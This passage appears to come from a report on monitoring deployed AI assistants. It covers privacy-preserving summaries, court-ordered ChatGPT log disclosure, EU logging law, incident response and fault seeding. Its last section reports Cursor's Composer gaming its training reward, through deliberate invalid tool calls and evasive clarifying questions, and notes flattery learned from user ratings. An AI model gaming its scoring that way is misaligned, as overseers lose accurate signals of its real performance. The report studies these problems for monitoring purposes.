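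Annamalai and colleagues tried the cautious version of their attack on Urania at ε = 25 and ε = 50, privacy settings they consider too weak for real use. With Claude models, 48% of the attacker's answers were right at ε = 25 and 65% at ε = 50, compared with 100% against Clio. Urania's noise can put an unrelated illness into a description, so the attacker can't rely on the description. But with Qwen models, every answer at ε = 50 was right. Urania's guarantee also applies to each conversation separately, so it is weaker for someone who has many.

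The evidence on Urania's usefulness is mixed. Annamalai and colleagues note that it covers noticeably fewer topics even at weak privacy settings. But a Google study that used it, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026), reports that evaluators preferred its summaries to ones made without privacy protection. Both findings can be true, since a summary built from frequent keywords may read well while rarer topics get no summary. The Google researchers had good reason to accept the loss of rarer topics, because the company restricts access to users' images especially tightly. The shop could use such a system to report what customers ask about, but it would need another way to find rare failures.

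### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

Private summaries don't protect the original conversations if a court orders the company to hand them over. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The duty to keep new output ended that September, but OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved.

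*OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also asked for 120 million conversation logs and accepted OpenAI's counter-offer of 20 million. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search those logs and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Judge Wang rejected this proposal in November, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026.

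OpenAI objected that each log contains a whole conversation. According to *Un juge fédéral de New York a confirmé une ordonnance obligeant OpenAI* (2026), the company compared reading one to listening to an entire private discussion instead of a five-second clip. But Judge Wang found that unrelated conversations were relevant too, because they could show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the plaintiffs' articles. Operators review random sessions for a similar reason, since a keyword search finds only what someone thought to look for.

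Judge Stein accepted that users had sincere privacy interests but found three safeguards sufficient: the smaller sample, the removal of identifying information and a court order limiting the use of the material. He also noted that users had "voluntarily submitted" their messages to OpenAI, unlike people whose phones are tapped. That argument is less convincing for people whom users wrote about. If the removal of identifying information failed in only 0.1% of the 20 million conversations, 20,000 would still identify someone.

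In July 2026, the news organisations asked for sanctions against OpenAI, accusing it of deleting logs and hiding its search tools (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). The sanctions could bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations as evidence. On 14 August, OpenAI asked the judge to reject the request and denied violating a preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). As of 2 November, the parties were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling on the main question, whether OpenAI's use of the articles was lawful (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

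### Duties to keep records and duties to limit them

The EU's AI Act will require some operators to keep logs. Its main duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

| Article | Who | Duty |
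|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, report risks and serious incidents, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan (post-market monitoring) |

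These duties were originally due in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month. The law moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

The shop's support assistant almost certainly isn't high-risk. But a system for evaluating its employees' performance or behaviour would be, and that could include software that grades their chats with the internal assistant. The shop would have to tell the affected employees about such a system before using it.

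The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers the support assistant too if the shop has customers in the EU. Under its data-minimisation rule, personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for a stated purpose. A related rule forbids keeping data in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires, so possible future use is a poor reason to store every transcript.

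The two laws are fairly easy to reconcile for event logs. The AI Act requires a record of relevant events, which needn't include every word a user typed, and its six-month minimum for keeping logs doesn't apply where data-protection law requires otherwise. If a rejected job applicant asks an employer after two months to erase her data, the employer can keep the log that the Act requires and delete her covering letter, unless it needs the letter for another legal reason.

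Post-market monitoring is harder to reconcile with data minimisation, because a provider can find some failures only by reading the recorded text. The best compromise is probably to keep a small random sample and delete it soon after, and the provider should write down why it needs a sample of that size.

Once a company expects a lawsuit, it generally has to stop deleting relevant records, even if it has promised users to delete them on a schedule. The shop should therefore set its deletion dates before any dispute arises, and build its software so that staff can pause deletion for the records a court needs while still deleting everyone else's.

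## Acting on alerts and testing the monitoring

A shop that keeps customers' conversations to find faults also needs a plan for what to do when it finds one. A participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops complained that it was "unclear… what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". An operator can write most of that plan in advance, and can also test whether its monitoring would raise an alert.

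### From an alert to a decision

Suppose the shop gets an alert on a Tuesday morning. The assistant reported 700 refunds as completed on Sunday, but 60 of them are missing from the ledger, compared with about 17 on a normal day (the shop and its figures are invented).

The shop should first confirm that the check behind the alert works. If the payment company sent its file late, the refunds may have gone through and only the check is wrong. An engineer can run the check on ten refunds that customers have confirmed receiving. If the alert came from an automated grader, the engineer can rerun the grader on stored sessions that people have labelled. Repeating this several times helps, because automated graders "disagree with themselves", as Saberidokht writes in *From weeks to a day*, an account of testing language models at Airbnb.

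A reviewer then reads 20 of the 60 sessions and finds that 15 involve refunds to gift cards. This suggests that about 45 of the 60 share a cause, although from a sample of 20 the number could plausibly be between 32 and 53. The order records give a better count. The shop released a new refund tool on Friday, and a search for unpaid gift-card refunds since then finds 170 customers.

| Response | When it is suitable | In this case |
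|---|---|---|
| Watch | The harm is small and the cause unclear | Not suitable, because customers are waiting for their money |
| Limit | One function is at fault | Send gift-card refunds to a member of staff |
| Roll back | The fault began with a release and the old version is safe | Return to the previous refund tool |
| Notify | People have lost something or may act on false information | Pay the 170 customers and tell them what happened |

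The shop can combine these responses. Limiting a function is often the fastest, so it can come before a rollback, as when OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions before restoring the old version. A rollback protects future customers but doesn't help the 170 who are still waiting. If the shop decides only to watch, it should set a date for the next decision and a level at which it will act. If the possible harm is severe, it should limit the function before checking the instrument, since an unnecessary hour without automatic refunds does little harm.

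The shop should also record what the alert showed, what the reviewer read, who made the decision and why. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, by the US advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center, lists similar steps from NIST's guidance on managing AI risks, including documenting the risks an organisation has accepted and preserving material for later review. A decision to do nothing especially needs a record, because it leaves no other trace.

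### Response times at Microsoft

The Microsoft study *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 in a service that runs language models. Monitors detected 115 of them (74%) before customers reported a problem. In 75 incidents (48%), engineers only watched, typically because the problem was brief or cleared up by itself. They changed code or settings in 44.

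Ranganathan and colleagues measure the time to mitigate from the start of the fault, so it includes the time before anyone noticed. A quarter of incidents took longer than about 32 hours to mitigate in April and 49 hours in May, an increase they attribute to manual fixes.

These figures mostly describe failures that software can easily recognise. About 74% of the incidents produced a general server error, and only about five of the 156 involved invalid output. The monitors' high detection rate is therefore weak evidence of how well they would detect a wrong return period.

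Monitors did less well in a broader set of incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared these incidents with those in Microsoft's other cloud services.

| | Generative AI services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported, not monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
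| Average time to mitigate, in undisclosed units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

Nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, which may explain part of the gap. Many of their monitors were also adapted from tools for other kinds of service, and it was often users who identified invalid output.

Engineers sometimes ended an incident before repairing its cause. Among the high-severity incidents, bugs in code caused 21.5%, but engineers ended only 7.6% by changing code. They ended 15.2% with a rollback, which is usually faster. After a rollback, engineers still need to repair the cause, or the same fault may return with the next release.

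### When one case is enough

Suppose the assistant shows one customer another customer's address in 1 of every 50,000 sessions, or about twice a week. A rule that raises an alert when 0.1% of sessions fail would trigger only if there were 100 such leaks in a week. Testing for a statistically significant increase would also be too slow. If the rate doubled to four a week, the shop would need about 12 weeks of data from before the change and 12 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the assistant would expose nearly 50 more addresses during those last 12 weeks.

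The intended rate of leaks is zero, so one confirmed leak should be enough to trigger a response. Flags need to be confirmed first because detection software makes mistakes, and switching off the assistant after each unconfirmed flag would be unreasonable. If the software wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 sessions, it will produce 100 false alarms a week along with the two real leaks. At three minutes each, a reviewer can check them all in about five hours, which is a reasonable amount of time to spend finding a leak.

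An alert for a small loss of quality needs to use a rate, because some customers find an answer unclear even in a good week. Chen and colleagues give a real example, a rule that opens a high-severity incident if a service's failure rate exceeds 4% over the past 60 minutes. They note that a lower threshold or a shorter period would make the monitor more sensitive but could cause more false alarms.

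The shop can't copy this rule directly, because the rule's false-alarm rate depends on traffic. At 100,000 sessions a week, the shop has about 600 an hour. If 3% of sessions normally fail, chance alone would push the hourly rate above 4% about 11 times a week. With 15-minute periods, this would happen about 110 times a week. Staff who receive that many false alarms will probably stop reading the alerts.

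The alert in Chen and colleagues' example also included a link to a troubleshooting guide and a count of each type of error. One line showed that an application's access keys had expired, which told the engineers the cause. Incidents with a guide ended sooner than those without one. This may be partly because teams write guides for familiar problems, but guides take little enough effort that they are worth attaching to every alert anyway.

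### Seeding faults on purpose

Incident records include only the faults that somebody found. To measure how many faults its monitoring misses, the shop has to know about some in advance. It can introduce harmless faults into a test copy of the assistant, have simulated customers place fake orders, and see which faults the monitoring detects.

Time-outs are easy to introduce deliberately and fairly easy to detect. A harder test in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) replaces a correct tool result with a wrong but plausible one, which raises no error. The shop could do this by making its order lookup return a delivery date two days after the real one.

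It helps to introduce one fault at a time. The experiments in *Beyond Microservices* (2026) did this on the servers behind a language model, under a steady load of five requests a second, so that each anomaly had a known cause. The test software also has to hide from the monitoring which faults it introduced. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that marks each introduced fault in the trace itself. The marks are useful for scoring, but a grader that can read them will find every fault, even if it couldn't detect them without the marks.

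Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed such marks in *When Agentic Executions Fail*. They seeded ten types of fault in five multi-agent applications, producing 250 faulty traces and 25 without a fault. They also checked that each fault had taken effect, so that detectors wouldn't be marked wrong for missing faults that never happened. Language models then read each trace and ranked the possible faults. The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, ranked the right type first in 24.8% of the faulty traces, compared with about 9% for random guessing, though its results varied greatly between types.

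| Seeded fault | Right type among DeepSeek's first three guesses |
|---|---|
| A tool returns an error | 24 of 25 |
| A request from one agent to another times out | 23 of 25 |
| A tool takes 15 seconds longer | 11 of 25 |
| A tool's response contains altered content | 4 of 25 |
| A guardrail (a check that enforces policy) passes a forbidden request | 1 of 25 |

The detector usually mistook a bypassed guardrail for a normal run because the false "pass" looks identical to a real one. Zhang and colleagues also gave smaller models a fault-free trace of the same task for comparison, which helped them detect some faults, such as unusually long outputs, but not the bypassed guardrail. A monitor has to compare the request with the policy to detect that fault.

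DeepSeek recognised 22 of the 25 fault-free traces and raised false alarms on the other three. At that 12% rate, a similar detector reading every session at the shop would raise about 12,000 false alarms a week. The models had no special training for the task, and Zhang and colleagues did not test simple rules, which could probably find a 15-second delay more reliably.

Seeding faults of different sizes also shows how small a fault the monitoring can detect. Chauvin and colleagues, who monitored live models by sending them the letter "x", first tested their method on 58 deliberately altered versions of each of five models, ranging from barely different to badly damaged. They also compared each original with itself 1,000 times to measure false alarms. The method could reliably detect the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A rival method that compares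 samples of text could do so only when half the weights were removed. The shop could similarly seed the same fault in 0.8%, 5% and 16% of sessions.

Past incidents can also supply test cases. After the Claude Code incidents of spring 2026, Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer on the code changes behind the bug that deleted earlier reasoning. Given enough of the surrounding code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This tested a pre-release check on only one bug, but an operator can replay old sessions through its monitoring in the same way. It should include some incidents that were not used to design the monitoring, because rules written after an incident will detect that incident.

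### An example with 20 faults

Suppose the shop seeds 20 faults, each in its own test copy for three days. Each fault affects 1% of sessions. The staff who watch the alerts don't know which copies are faulty. Another copy runs without faults for four weeks. All the results below are invented.

| Kind of fault | Seeded | Detected | Median delay when detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service fault | 5 | 5 | 12 minutes |
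| Task not completed | 5 | 5 | 26 hours |
| Wrong answer about shop policy | 5 | 3 | 41 hours |
| Response that customers like but that does harm | 5 | 1 | 60 hours |
| All | 20 | 14 | 26 hours |

The monitoring detected 70% of the 20 faults, but with so few faults, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. The rates in individual rows are even less certain. Detecting five out of five faults is consistent with a true rate as low as 57%, and detecting one out of five is consistent with anything from 4% to 62%. The shop would need about 80 faults to estimate the overall share to within 10 percentage points.

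The shop could also mistake chance for improvement. If it changes its rules and then detects 17 of 20 new faults, the share rises from 70% to 85%, but monitoring with a true detection rate of 70% would detect 17 or more about one time in nine. Running the old and new rules on the same faults gives a fairer comparison. The share detected also depends on which faults the shop chooses, and it might have detected all 20 if they had been service faults.

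The median delay of 26 hours leaves out the six faults the monitoring missed. If the shop counts those as taking more than three days, the median for all 20 is 34 hours. In real use, a fault in 1% of sessions would affect about 155 customers in 26 hours. Most of the delay for uncompleted tasks comes from the shop's definition, which allows 24 hours for an order to appear. A shorter wait would catch failures sooner but would also flag orders that are merely slow.

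The fault-free copy produced six false alarms in four weeks, or 1.5 a week, with a plausible range of about 0.6 to 3.3. Real customers vary more than simulated ones, so the live system will probably produce more. If the shop has one real fault a month and the monitoring has a 70% chance of detecting it, about one alert in ten will be real. Staff should know this figure so they don't take a run of false alarms as proof that the monitoring is broken.

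### When a measure becomes a target

Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops named Goodhart's law as a major challenge. Goodhart's law is the idea that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it to control what it measures. If the shop pays a bonus to the team with the fewest false alarms, a team can earn it equally well by writing better rules or by raising every threshold until hardly anything triggers an alert.

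Training can have the same effect on a model. The company behind the code editor Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on signals from users' reactions, and can release a new version as often as every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two ways the model exploited the scoring. In one, the software initially discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail and avoid the penalty. The company then began to count invalid calls as failures.

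The other case was harder to spot because the behaviour looked sensible. Part of Composer's score depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened. The company noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the scoring.

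Jackson and colleagues still make a good case for training on live feedback. Simulated users differ from real ones, so a model trained only on simulations learns some of the simulation's errors, and an operator that ignores real reactions loses the best evidence of what users want. They also argue that fooling real users is harder than gaming a benchmark, so each attempt to exploit the score "essentially becomes a bug report". In a trial with users, a version of Composer trained this way had 2.28% more edits that stayed in the code and 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

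That argument works when users notice the problem. A programmer will probably object to an assistant that only asks questions, but a customer who believes a wrong return period won't report it. If she gives the answer a thumbs-up, training on that rating makes the wrong answer more likely, as OpenAI's experience with thumbs data suggests. The trial's two measures are also close to the kind of reaction Composer was trained on, so they can't fully show whether the code improved.

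The shop could train on feedback and still keep some evidence separate by excluding a random 10% of customers from training and using their sessions only for monitoring. But an assistant that has learned to flatter will flatter those customers too, so the shop also needs measures that it doesn't use to score training examples or set bonuses, such as the refund ledger and experts' reviews. Cursor partly achieves this separation by running each new Composer through a set of tests before release.

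A separate measure can become misleading even if the model never trains on it, because engineers may use it to choose between versions. Suppose reviewers check 500 sessions from each of ten versions of the assistant, and all ten have a true failure rate of 4%. By chance, the best-scoring version will appear to fail in only about 2.7% of sessions. If the engineers choose that version and report its score, they will be reporting an improvement that doesn't exist. Reviewers should therefore check a fresh sample of sessions from the chosen version. If they find a real fault, engineers can still write new training examples for it, but they should test the repair on different sessions from the ones that revealed the fault.
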